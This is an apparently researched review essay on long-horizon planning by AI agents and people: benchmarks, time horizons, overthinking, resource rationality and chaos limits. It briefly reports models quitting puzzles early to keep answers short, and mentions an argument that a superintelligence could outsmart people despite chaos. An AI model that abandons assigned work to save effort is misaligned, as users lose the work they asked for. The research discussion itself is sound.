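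A language model with a finite context window is a finite-state machine, but by itself this is a weak limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of 100,000 tokens can hold 10 to the power of 500,000 different texts. An ordinary laptop is a finite-state machine too, since its memory is finite. An agent can also go beyond its window by keeping notes in files. Viriyasuthee shows that an agent with unlimited, revisable external memory can carry out any computation that a program can.

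How an agent uses its notes affects how much work it has to do. Many agents split a task into subtasks and finish them one at a time, returning to the main task after each. If they can't look up the results of earlier subtasks, they may have to repeat those subtasks. Suppose a project has thirty stages, and each stage after the second needs the results of the two before it. An agent that works out those results afresh every time performs about 1.7 million stages of work, while an agent that stores them performs thirty. Tools also save work, because an agent can write and run a short program instead of carrying out every step of a repetitive calculation itself.

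### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known claim that planning collapses came from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

- Tower of Hanoi, the disc-moving puzzle described earlier;
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue counters in a line have to change places by sliding or jumping;
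- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there;
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

On easy versions, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on harder versions, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Close to that size, the reasoning models began to write fewer reasoning tokens, although they were mostly well below their token limit. Even when the prompt included a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop a general ability to solve planning problems.

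In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the failures on the design of the tests. The clearest error was in River Crossing, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. But this doesn't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves, although it nearly always solved a Tower of Hanoi that needs 31. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model's training data contained few examples of River Crossing. If so, familiarity with the puzzle mattered more than the number of moves in this case.

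Lawsen also argued that the models didn't have enough room to write out their solutions. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows at most 12 discs. As Lawsen acknowledged, though, most models collapsed before nine discs, well within the limit. Some may have stopped early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long.

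In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always succeeded. Programming courses often set this exercise, so the result shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could have discovered it. A model that knows the method but fails to write out the moves has trouble carrying out a plan, which is a different weakness from being unable to make one.

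### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps, and one that is 99.9 percent reliable has the same chance of completing 1,000.

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi, so a small, constant error rate per move is enough to make performance appear to collapse as discs are added. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution.

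| Discs | Moves | 99 percent reliable per move | 99.9 percent reliable per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 percent | 97 percent |
| 6 | 63 | 53 percent | 94 percent |
| 7 | 127 | 28 percent | 88 percent |
| 8 | 255 | 8 percent | 77 percent |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6 percent | 60 percent |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003 percent | 36 percent |

The less reliable agent usually succeeds with five discs and almost always fails with nine, though no move is harder than any other. A fixed chance of error per move can't explain every failure that Shojaee and colleagues found, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past the 100th move without a mistake when there were ten discs, but made its first mistake before the 50th move when there were 12.

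Sinha and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the length of task that an agent completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, the task can be 693 steps long. On a test of single steps, this improvement is less than one percentage point, and it might look as if progress had stalled.

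Real agents depart from the formula's assumptions in both directions. They can notice and correct mistakes. An agent that is 99 percent reliable but corrects nine out of ten of its errors does as well as one that is 99.9 percent reliable.

But one error can also lead to others. In another version of their adding task, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word at a time and had them keep a running total without reasoning first. The models had no planning to do and almost never got the first step wrong, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th step without an error. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, its later answers got worse, apparently because it continued the pattern of errors, and this happened even with much larger models.

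Models trained to reason before answering did not. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single answer and be right at least 80 percent of the time. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could add 432.

A system whose individual steps are unreliable can also complete very long tasks if it checks each step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each copy received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and proposed one move. For each move, the system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

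Voting is so effective because independent errors rarely agree often enough to win. If each answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers are the same, the chance that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a million, and a lead of four reduces it to about one in a hundred million. The system can therefore handle a much longer task with only a few more votes per step, as long as the copies don't all make the same mistake. One of the million steps took 18 rounds of voting.

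This experiment tested how well a system can carry out a plan. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they left open how a system could find a good division for itself. If the strategy had been wrong, voting would only have made the system follow it more reliably.

The short prompts may have helped too. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) proved under simplifying assumptions that a model makes more errors per step as irrelevant text accumulates in its context. They trained small models to work in a loop, reading one short instruction at a time from an external memory. These models solved more than 99 percent of new Blocks World problems and did as well on a puzzle about sorting pancakes by flipping part of the stack. Another version solved Towers of Hanoi with up to 20 discs. However, the models learned a known method for each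 puzzle from their training examples and did not have to find one themselves.

### Finding a plan without being given the method

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested whether models could find plans for themselves. They created 360 new problems of eight kinds, based on those of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some involved up to 477 blocks, and some needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models worked without tools, and a program checked every plan. The classical planners in the comparison had 30 minutes per problem.

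Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, solved more problems than any of the classical planners. The table compares it with the best of them, Scorpion Maidu, on five of the eight kinds of problem and overall. The last column shows the results when random strings replaced every meaningful name, so the model couldn't use the names to infer what trucks or blocks are for.

| Kind of problem (45 of each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
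|---|---|---|---|
| Making and serving sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Directing planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| All eight kinds (360) | 234 | 245 | 231 |

The models improved quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none of these problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Several of the models' plans were more than 200 steps long, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps, so length alone didn't prevent them from solving a problem.

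Scrambling the names made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5's score fell to 152. Gemini often recognised puzzles such as Sokoban from their structure alone, which may have helped it. But it solved only seven fewer problems across the four kinds that it never recognised.

The models did best on problems where the same routine works over and over. In the spanner problems, for example, a worker walks one way along a path and can pick up every spanner on the way. Gemini did much worse than the classical planner on the rover problems and on Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the goal unreachable. This suggests that Gemini was better at spotting a general routine than at searching when no routine works, although comparing eight kinds of problem can't establish that.

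Any valid plan counted as a success. Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners are still far better at finding the shortest plan, and that they often need only seconds on one processor, while a language model needs a large cluster of chips. An agent with tools could pass the problem to a classical planner, but only if it can state the goal, the actions and their effects exactly, which is often difficult outside puzzles.

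### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks an agent can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate on this curve falls to 50 percent.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If errors compounded as in the simple formula, agents would have to cut their fatal errors per hour of work by about 90 percent each year to keep up this pace.

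Individual estimates can be very uncertain. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for one model.

A long time horizon shows that an agent can keep a large piece of work on track, but it doesn't measure planning alone. A person may need a day for a task mainly because they have to read unfamiliar documentation, which a model may already know. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR has listed ways in which its original tasks differ from ordinary work. Few of them required using a scarce resource efficiently, and few severely penalized a single mistake, yet setting priorities matters most under those conditions.

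METR's November 2026 tests included some tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a time horizon measured on checkable tasks may not apply to them.

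Success rates inside AI companies also suggest shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates for agents working alone on the company's own research tasks.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| Four to eight hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate already allows for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. These figures differ from METR's partly because the two sources measure time differently. An expert who knows the company's code may finish in an hour what would take one of METR's testers most of a day.

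OpenAI's figures can also help show whether length itself is the obstacle. If errors compounded at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. A success rate of 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks would then fall to about 21 percent on tasks twice as long, but the actual rate was 35 percent. For March, the same calculation gives 5 percent, but the actual rate was 13 percent.

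One explanation is that some tasks are hard for agents at any length, while others stay manageable even when long. In support of this, agents in the same data succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers may also give agents long tasks only when they expect the agents to succeed, which would make the decline in success with length look smaller than it is.

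### Freelance projects and running a business

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Evaluators count how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

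It is hard to tell how much of this rise came from better planning. Many early agents handed in damaged files, left out parts of the project or produced poor work. An agent that can't draw a convincing building will fail however well it organises the project. The client's brief also specifies what to produce, so the agent has to work out intermediate goals but doesn't have to decide what is worth doing.

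An agent that runs a business has more of these decisions to make. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had agents manage a simulated vending machine. The agents order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but a full run uses more than 20 million tokens, far more than the context window can hold.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with money and stock worth $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model failed badly in some runs. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and some then got stuck on irrelevant matters and rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so lack of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

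In a later version of the test, the agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. This estimate lets researchers compare an agent with what good planning could achieve, whereas METR's tests and the Remote Labor Index compare agents with people. However, it applies only to the simulator, and real customers and suppliers may behave differently.

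*Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real store in its San Francisco office, which lost money. The agent did not accept a $100 offer for a pack of soft drinks that would have cost it $15, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. These were poor judgements about single deals, so they would have been just as costly in a shop that opened for one day.

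Later in 2025, Anthropic switched to newer models, gave the agent better tools for tracking stock and costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before it promised anything to a customer. The shop then largely stopped losing money. Because Anthropic made these changes together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better planning and how much from a simple rule to check costs first.

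## Whether people and AI systems think hardest where it pays

Anthropic's shopkeeping agent lost money partly on deals it could have ruled out by quickly checking its costs. Other AI systems write pages of reasoning about simple arithmetic. An agent would avoid both mistakes by thinking longest about the decisions that more thought is most likely to improve. These aren't always the hardest decisions. More thought adds little when the answer is obvious, the problem is hopeless, or the best options are about equally good.

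In games and puzzles, people come fairly close to this ideal, with some persistent exceptions. Language models usually write more when solving harder problems, but there is much less evidence that they think more when the extra thinking is worth more.

### Paying to look ahead

Psychologists can't watch people plan, so one group designed a game in which people had to click to see the possible outcomes of their moves. In each round, a participant moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Each spot on the web held a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, hidden until the participant clicked on it, and every click meant a three-second wait. The clicks showed which outcomes people considered, in what order, and when they thought they had seen enough.

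The researchers calculated the most anyone could expect to earn with a given number of clicks. The 95 people in the first experiment averaged 0.92 points a round less than this maximum, but 4.94 points more than they would have earned by clicking at random. This comparison shows how well people used the clicks they made, whatever a click was worth to them, but not whether they made the right number.

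In a second experiment, with 298 people, the large gains and losses could appear anywhere on a path, only at its start or only at its end. It is efficient to follow one path to its end before looking at another if they are all at the ends, but better to check the start of every path first if they are all at the starts. People changed their order of search accordingly. In seven of eight environments across four experiments, a model of ideal planning predicted people's clicks better than any combination of standard heuristics.

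People departed from the ideal planner in two main ways. When they could click anywhere, they preferred to work forwards from the start. In one environment, 92 percent of their clicks followed from a spot they had already uncovered, compared with 76 percent for the ideal planner. This habit did them little harm. When deciding whether to stop, they also paid too little attention to how far the best path was ahead of the next best. A large lead means further looking is unlikely to change the choice.

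The task was easier than most real planning. Everything a participant uncovered stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember it, and people practised the same task many times with immediate feedback. Participants were also given the web ready-made. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) argue in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* that people simplify their picture of a task, whereas standard accounts assume that they start with a complete picture and search it with heuristics. Someone crossing a crowded room, for example, might plan a route around the tables without representing the paintings on the walls. Clicks on a ready-made web can't reveal this kind of simplification.

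### Twelve million games of chess

Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested the same prediction outside the laboratory, using about 12.5 million online games. For each position, they had the chess program Stockfish choose a move twice, first looking one step ahead and then fifteen. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference between the two moves in the player's chance of winning. If Stockfish chose the same move both times, the benefit was zero.

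Players thought longer where the benefit was larger. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when deeper search added 40 percentage points to the chance of winning than when it added nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players adjusted their time modestly more.

Players also thought longer in positions where deeper search could easily have changed which move looked best but didn't. An ideal agent would do this too, because it can't know in advance whether more thinking will change its choice.

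Chess is unusual in that researchers can measure the price of time directly, from how often players with less time on the clock go on to lose. The price rises faster than the time spent, and it is higher when little time remains. Suppose that using t of the remaining T seconds lowers the chance of winning by a(t/T)ᵇ, where a and b are fixed numbers and b is greater than 1. The longest a player should think in order to gain G is then

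t = T(G/a)^(1/b)

If b is 2, four times the benefit justifies only twice the thinking time. Players' thinking times did level off like this as the benefit grew. Decision times also level off in many other tasks, where people may not be weighing benefit against time, but a general tendency to level off wouldn't explain why chess players also adjusted their thinking time to the length of the game and to the seconds added after each move.

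Players matched ideal play only roughly. An ideal player would move faster as the clock ran down, but real players were slowest when they had a moderate amount of time left, possibly because they had prepared their openings and so made their early moves quickly. Even with the same time remaining and the same benefit from thinking, they moved at different speeds in different kinds of game, as if they had learned a typical pace for each.

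### Practice and time pressure

Time is an imperfect measure of thought because practice lets people do more with each second. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues had 30 people play five sessions of a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a search program to each person's moves to estimate how far ahead that person was looking. In the last session, people looked about one move further ahead than in the first, although they played faster. The same increase appeared among 1,000 users of a phone app.

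The players' ratings rose by 90 points over the five sessions. The researchers estimated that deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and overlooking fewer features of the board for 46. Newcomers to a game seem to plan more simply, using the "fast and flat" simulation described in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*.

Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time, they planned further ahead but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more. The estimated planning depths of four to six moves come from a model that stops searching at a random point. People probably stop more sensibly, so their real depth is likely to be lower.

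### Stopping at a loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that people kept a habit even when it lost them money. They had 46 people move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and each move brought a fixed gain or loss. Participants had to plan two to eight moves, and eight moves allow 256 sequences. Some routes led through a large loss to a gain of 140.

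The large loss was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third. People in the first group could ignore every route beyond the large loss without earning less, because an equally good route always avoided it. People in the other two groups earned less if they ignored those routes.

In the researchers' model, a person may stop thinking ahead after any move and treat the rest of the route as worth nothing. Suppose someone stops half the time after a move that loses 70. A gain of 140 on the next move then counts for only 70 on average, so a route worth 70 seems worth nothing.

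The model estimated that 40 of the 46 participants were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves. This tendency was about as strong when it led to worse outcomes as when it didn't. People also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but that alone couldn't explain the results.

Ignoring what lies beyond a large loss is a reasonable heuristic, and it can nearly halve the work of planning three moves. But if people had weighed its benefits against its drawbacks, they would have relied on it less when the loss was only 70, and they did not. Huys and colleagues conclude that it is a reflex. A defender of resource rationality could reply that working out when to suppress a reflex also takes thought, and that people had only a 90-minute session to learn. That may be true, but the theory's critics object to this kind of after-the-fact adjustment.

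### Searching after the gains have stopped

People can also think for too long. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. Participants earned more the closer their selection's value was to the best possible.

Participants found the best selection in 37 percent of their attempts. They tried about 14 selections per attempt, and 14 random ones would have included the best only about 10 percent of the time. When they missed it, they usually came close, and their final selections averaged 97.4 percent of the maximum value, compared with 85.3 percent for a knapsack filled at random.

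The success rate ranged from under 3 percent on the hardest problem to 74 percent on the easiest. One predictor, taken from computer science, was the number of items a solver must choose correctly before it can fill the rest of the knapsack by ranking items by value per unit of weight. In the earlier example with ten hours and three tasks, an agent that only ranks the tasks chooses the six-hour one and earns 66 points. If it first puts in one of the five-hour tasks and then uses the ranking, it adds the other and earns 100, so the number is one. Participants found the best selection less often as this number rose, and also when there were more items.

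However, participants came closest to the maximum value on the problems where they least often reached it. These problems were therefore not the hard ones for someone willing to accept a near-best answer.

People spent most of their time searching without improving their selection. Their average improvement soon fell to zero, yet they submitted an answer only after 172 seconds on average. They must have placed some value on their time, because they almost never used the full four minutes. One likely reason they kept searching is that they couldn't tell from looking at a knapsack whether it was the best one. People who had found the best selection, often quickly, did not seem to realise it.

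Later knapsack experiments also suggest that the amount of effort people make is a poor guide to its quality. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* reports that computational complexity affects how much effort people make, how long they take and how well they do. *Not so smart?* tested people on eight knapsack problems and found that "smart" drugs increased their effort but made it less effective. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, people judged whether any selection of items could reach a target value. They were right 78 percent of the time on average, but individual scores ranged from 48 percent, about what guessing would give, to 95 percent.

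### Longer answers to harder problems

Language models also vary how much they think. *GIM* (2026), a test with questions that each draw on several mental skills, found that token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty. This held for nearly every model, at every level of thinking users could select.

The extra tokens often help. *DyCon* (2026) reports that making models skip their reasoning hurt performance much less on simple arithmetic problems than on hard ones.

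In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) looked at how models think as well as how much. They gave 3,000 puzzles to two DeepSeek and two Qwen models. Each puzzle was like a panel of 3 to 16 switches and a light, with a record of several trials. The puzzle included the logical rule that linked two of the switches to the light, and the model had to work out which two.

A model can check each pair of switches against all the trials, or it can go through the trials and eliminate pairs. Elimination works well if the light comes on only when both switches are on. Suppose eight of the 16 switches are on and the light is lit. The two switches that control the light must be among those eight, which leaves 28 of the 120 possible pairs. If the light instead comes on when exactly one of the two switches is on, 64 pairs are left.

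The models mostly checked pairs one at a time in the smallest puzzles and relied more on elimination as the number of switches grew. With the second kind of rule, where elimination helps less, the DeepSeek models made this change less often and the Qwen models hardly made it at all. A model that had to answer immediately, without reasoning, soon did no better than chance.

Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from longer reasoning even if nobody rewards a model for saving effort. Their results support the weaker conclusion that these models adapt their method to the structure of a problem. The experiment didn't penalize longer reasoning, so it can't show whether a model stopped at the right point. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models avoided elimination where keeping track of the remaining pairs took more effort than it saved, but they did not measure that effort.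 The number of switches and trials also explained only a small part of the variation in the models' choice of method.

### Reasoning past the answer

*CODA* (2026) gives a simple example of a problem that a model might overthink. Danny finds 65 wrappers and 5 bottle caps in a park, and the question is how many more wrappers than caps he found. The problem also mentions the size of his collection, which doesn't affect the answer. A model trained in the usual way often restated easy problems like this one and discussed irrelevant details before solving them.

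Researchers can measure overthinking by interrupting a model and asking for its answer so far. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) counts reasoning as necessary only up to the point where the model can first answer correctly. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that in all six models it tested, between 41 and 74 percent of the reasoning was redundant by its measure. The amount of redundant reasoning varied considerably when the same model tried the same question again.

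Figures like these can overstate the waste, because the researchers had the right answer and the model had to work without it. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time after 1,000 tokens, and another 1,000 tokens of checking would correct half of its errors. Checking would raise its accuracy to 95 percent, but it would change only 5 answers in 100 and look redundant for the rest. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. Similarly, the chess players who thought hard and then played the obvious move didn't know in advance that thinking wouldn't change their choice.

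Further reasoning can make an answer worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. It was right 54 percent of the time when its reasoning ran to between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, but only 47 percent of the time at 12,000 to 16,000. Harder problems tend to produce longer answers, but length itself probably caused some of the decline, because accuracy still fell from 54 to 48 percent when the researchers controlled the length. On one standard mathematics test, the best amount of reasoning ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to about 7,500 for the hardest.

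A model can write too much and still give each idea too little thought. Guo describes research from 2025 in which models used more than three times as many tokens in wrong answers as in right ones and switched approach about five times as often. They were abandoning ideas before working them out. Limiting the length of their answers would not be enough to fix this.

It is harder to judge the reasoning models that wrote less as Apple's puzzles became too difficult for them. They stopped too early if more thought would have solved the puzzles, but they were right to save the tokens if they were going to fail anyway.

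### Whether agents recognise a simple task

An agent with tools can also waste effort by reading files it doesn't need. In *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, Yin and Feng (2026) propose that an agent should guess how big a task is, try the smallest plan that might work, and look further only if a test fails. On 121 simulated software edits, this method succeeded every time and cost 85 percent less than reading everything first and 16 percent less than a more selective method.

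This simulation contained no language model. Yin and Feng wrote the agents' behaviour themselves, so the 85 percent figure shows how wasteful an extremely cautious agent would be, and real agents may be nothing like that. When they gave GPT-4o five edits to make to a real ten-file program, it opened between one and four files on average, even when told to read everything first. It used 18 percent fewer tokens when told to start small than when told to be thorough, but only 4 percent fewer than with ordinary instructions. On two of the five edits, it used the most tokens when told to start small.

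The simulation is more useful for showing that a rough guess can be enough. Yin and Feng reworded the tasks so that the agent judged their size correctly only 67 percent of the time, down from 85 percent. It still completed every task, at 9 percent higher cost. With the original wording but no second try, it failed on 15 percent of them. An agent can therefore be optimistic if a reliable test will expose its mistakes, but that condition is hard to meet outside software and mathematics.

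### Training models to weigh the cost of thought

Developers can also train a model to decide how much to think. The simplest way is to reward correct answers and subtract a penalty for length:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tokens)

Suppose the penalty λ subtracts 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens. Cutting the reasoning on an easy problem from 1,200 tokens to 600 then gains 0.06, as long as the answer stays correct. On a hard problem, an extra 5,000 tokens might raise the chance of success from 30 to 70 percent, which gains 0.4 but loses 0.5, so the model learns to give up. Because giving up is right for a user who wants a quick guess but not for one who badly needs the answer, a single penalty can't suit both.

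Several newer methods are meant to match the amount of reasoning to a problem's difficulty. *When2Think* (2026) trained a model to choose whether to reason and for how long. On the easiest problems in a mathematics test, the model got 95.8 percent right using an average of 619 tokens, compared with 1,199 for an ordinary reasoning model. On the hardest, it used 2,276 fewer tokens than the ordinary model and was just as accurate.

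On a set of problems that testers had altered to cause mistakes, the model used more tokens, and its chance of getting at least one of three attempts right rose by 6.3 percentage points. A model that had only learned to be brief would not have done this. Yin and Feng also cite a method that sets the level of effort separately for each step of an agent's work. It used up to 52.7 percent fewer reasoning tokens with similar success.

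This kind of training applies bounded optimality, with the developer as the designer. The learned behavior will suit the problems the model trained on, but the model may misjudge how much thought an unfamiliar problem needs.

### Similar patterns with different causes

The experiments on people and on language models measure different things, and they differ in whether thinking has a price.

| Task | What researchers counted | What more thinking used up |
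|---|---|---|
| Spider's web | Clicks | Three seconds per click |
| Online chess | Seconds per move | Time left on the clock |
| Four-in-a-row | Moves looked ahead, estimated from play | Time, when there was a limit |
| Knapsack | Seconds and changes to the selection | Nothing that affected payment |
| Questions for language models | Tokens or characters | Usually nothing that affected the score |

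People and language models both take longer over harder problems, but that alone doesn't show that either is weighing the value of thought. Long multiplication takes longer with longer numbers because there are more steps. Hu and colleagues found that the length of the models' answers increased linearly with the number of switches and the number of trials, but any method that works through the data might produce that pattern.

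A more telling experiment would keep the problem the same and change how much effort thinking takes or how much it can gain. Huys and colleagues came close by changing the size of the loss, and found that people's habit stayed the same. For a language model, researchers could set a single token limit for a whole batch of questions worth different amounts, then see whether the model uses more of its tokens on the questions where reasoning helps most. Most studies of language models have varied only the difficulty.

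Even when people and models make the same mistake, the reasons may differ. The knapsack players probably kept searching because they couldn't tell that they had finished. A language model may keep checking because its developers rewarded correct answers and never penalised length, in which case we should expect it to overthink. This would fit the contrast in the title of *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026). People in the box experiment stopped following a route when they met a large loss, whereas language models drop promising ideas without losing anything.

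Many of the detailed findings about AI come from models far behind the best of December 2026, including GPT-4o from 2024 and DeepSeek and Qwen models from 2025. Tests of several models in May and October 2026 produced the broader findings that models write more about harder questions and that much of this writing doesn't improve the answer. These broader findings are more likely to hold for the newest systems, though the percentages may not. Guo also cites evidence that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable. A stronger model that reasoned for as long as its predecessor would therefore overthink more.

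## Whether missing information limits long-range plans more than computation does

More thinking helps an agent only as far as its information allows. Suppose a farmer must choose between a crop that needs a wet summer and one that needs a dry summer. If both kinds of summer are equally likely and nothing observable in spring helps predict which is coming, a planner with unlimited computing power would still choose wrongly half the time. Some researchers think most long-range plans resemble the farmer's. If they are right, long-range plans would remain unreliable even with unlimited computation.

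This difficulty would remain even if the agent had unlimited computation, unlike the earlier problem of planning with hidden facts, where the agent knew the odds but the calculation was intractable.

### How small errors grow

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. If an error doubles at each step, a measurement error of ε becomes 2ⁿε after n steps. A forecast that is useful until the error reaches Δ therefore lasts for

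n = log₂(Δ/ε)

steps. Measuring a million times more precisely adds log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 steps. Adding 20 more would take another millionfold improvement.

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculated how quickly small errors grow in pinball. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

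Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, turned this into a general argument. They imagine a system that has unlimited computing power but must obey the laws of physics. It can't measure anything perfectly, because quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty. Chaos can magnify that uncertainty until it affects everyday events. Beyond that point, no amount of intelligence can produce a reliable prediction, and intelligence is much less useful for planning.

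Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable. For example, we can predict that next July in Paris will be warmer than next January. But in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson suspect that people are partly unpredictable in this way, since single neurons can behave chaotically, but they leave open whether chaos in the brain amplifies atomic uncertainty enough to affect behaviour.

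### Steering instead of predicting

A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a LessWrong discussion of the argument, replied that people would ask such a system for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things, and that nobody would ask it for those predictions. Another post, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do but argues that this wouldn't stop it from outsmarting people.

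An agent that can correct its course may not need to predict far ahead. Suppose an error of one millimetre doubles every second. Without correction, it grows to more than a kilometre in 20 seconds. An agent that measures its position to within a millimetre every second, and corrects it accurately, never drifts more than two millimetres and needs to look only one second ahead. Chaos can even help, because it lets small corrections have large effects. The physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that tiny, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system close to a regular motion.

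An agent can also avoid chaotic situations. Pinball players improve partly by keeping the ball away from the disks, and a commenter on *you can’t predict a game of pinball* thought that control usually works this way. The commenter considered it foolish to get into situations that demand genius when avoiding them would bring the same result.

These replies work when the agent finds out about errors quickly and can still correct them. If the agent in the example could correct its position only every ten seconds, it would drift by about a metre between corrections. A company that needs five years to build a factory may learn in the fourth year that nobody wants the product. The foresight a plan needs therefore depends on how long the agent must wait between committing and being able to adjust. A thirty-year plan made of reversible monthly decisions may need less foresight than a single decision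 to build a dam.

### What machine learning did for weather forecasts

Weather is the best case for measuring these limits, because forecasters can check their predictions every day. Meteorologists have long put the limit of detailed forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to a 1966 report of errors doubling every five days in an early computer model.

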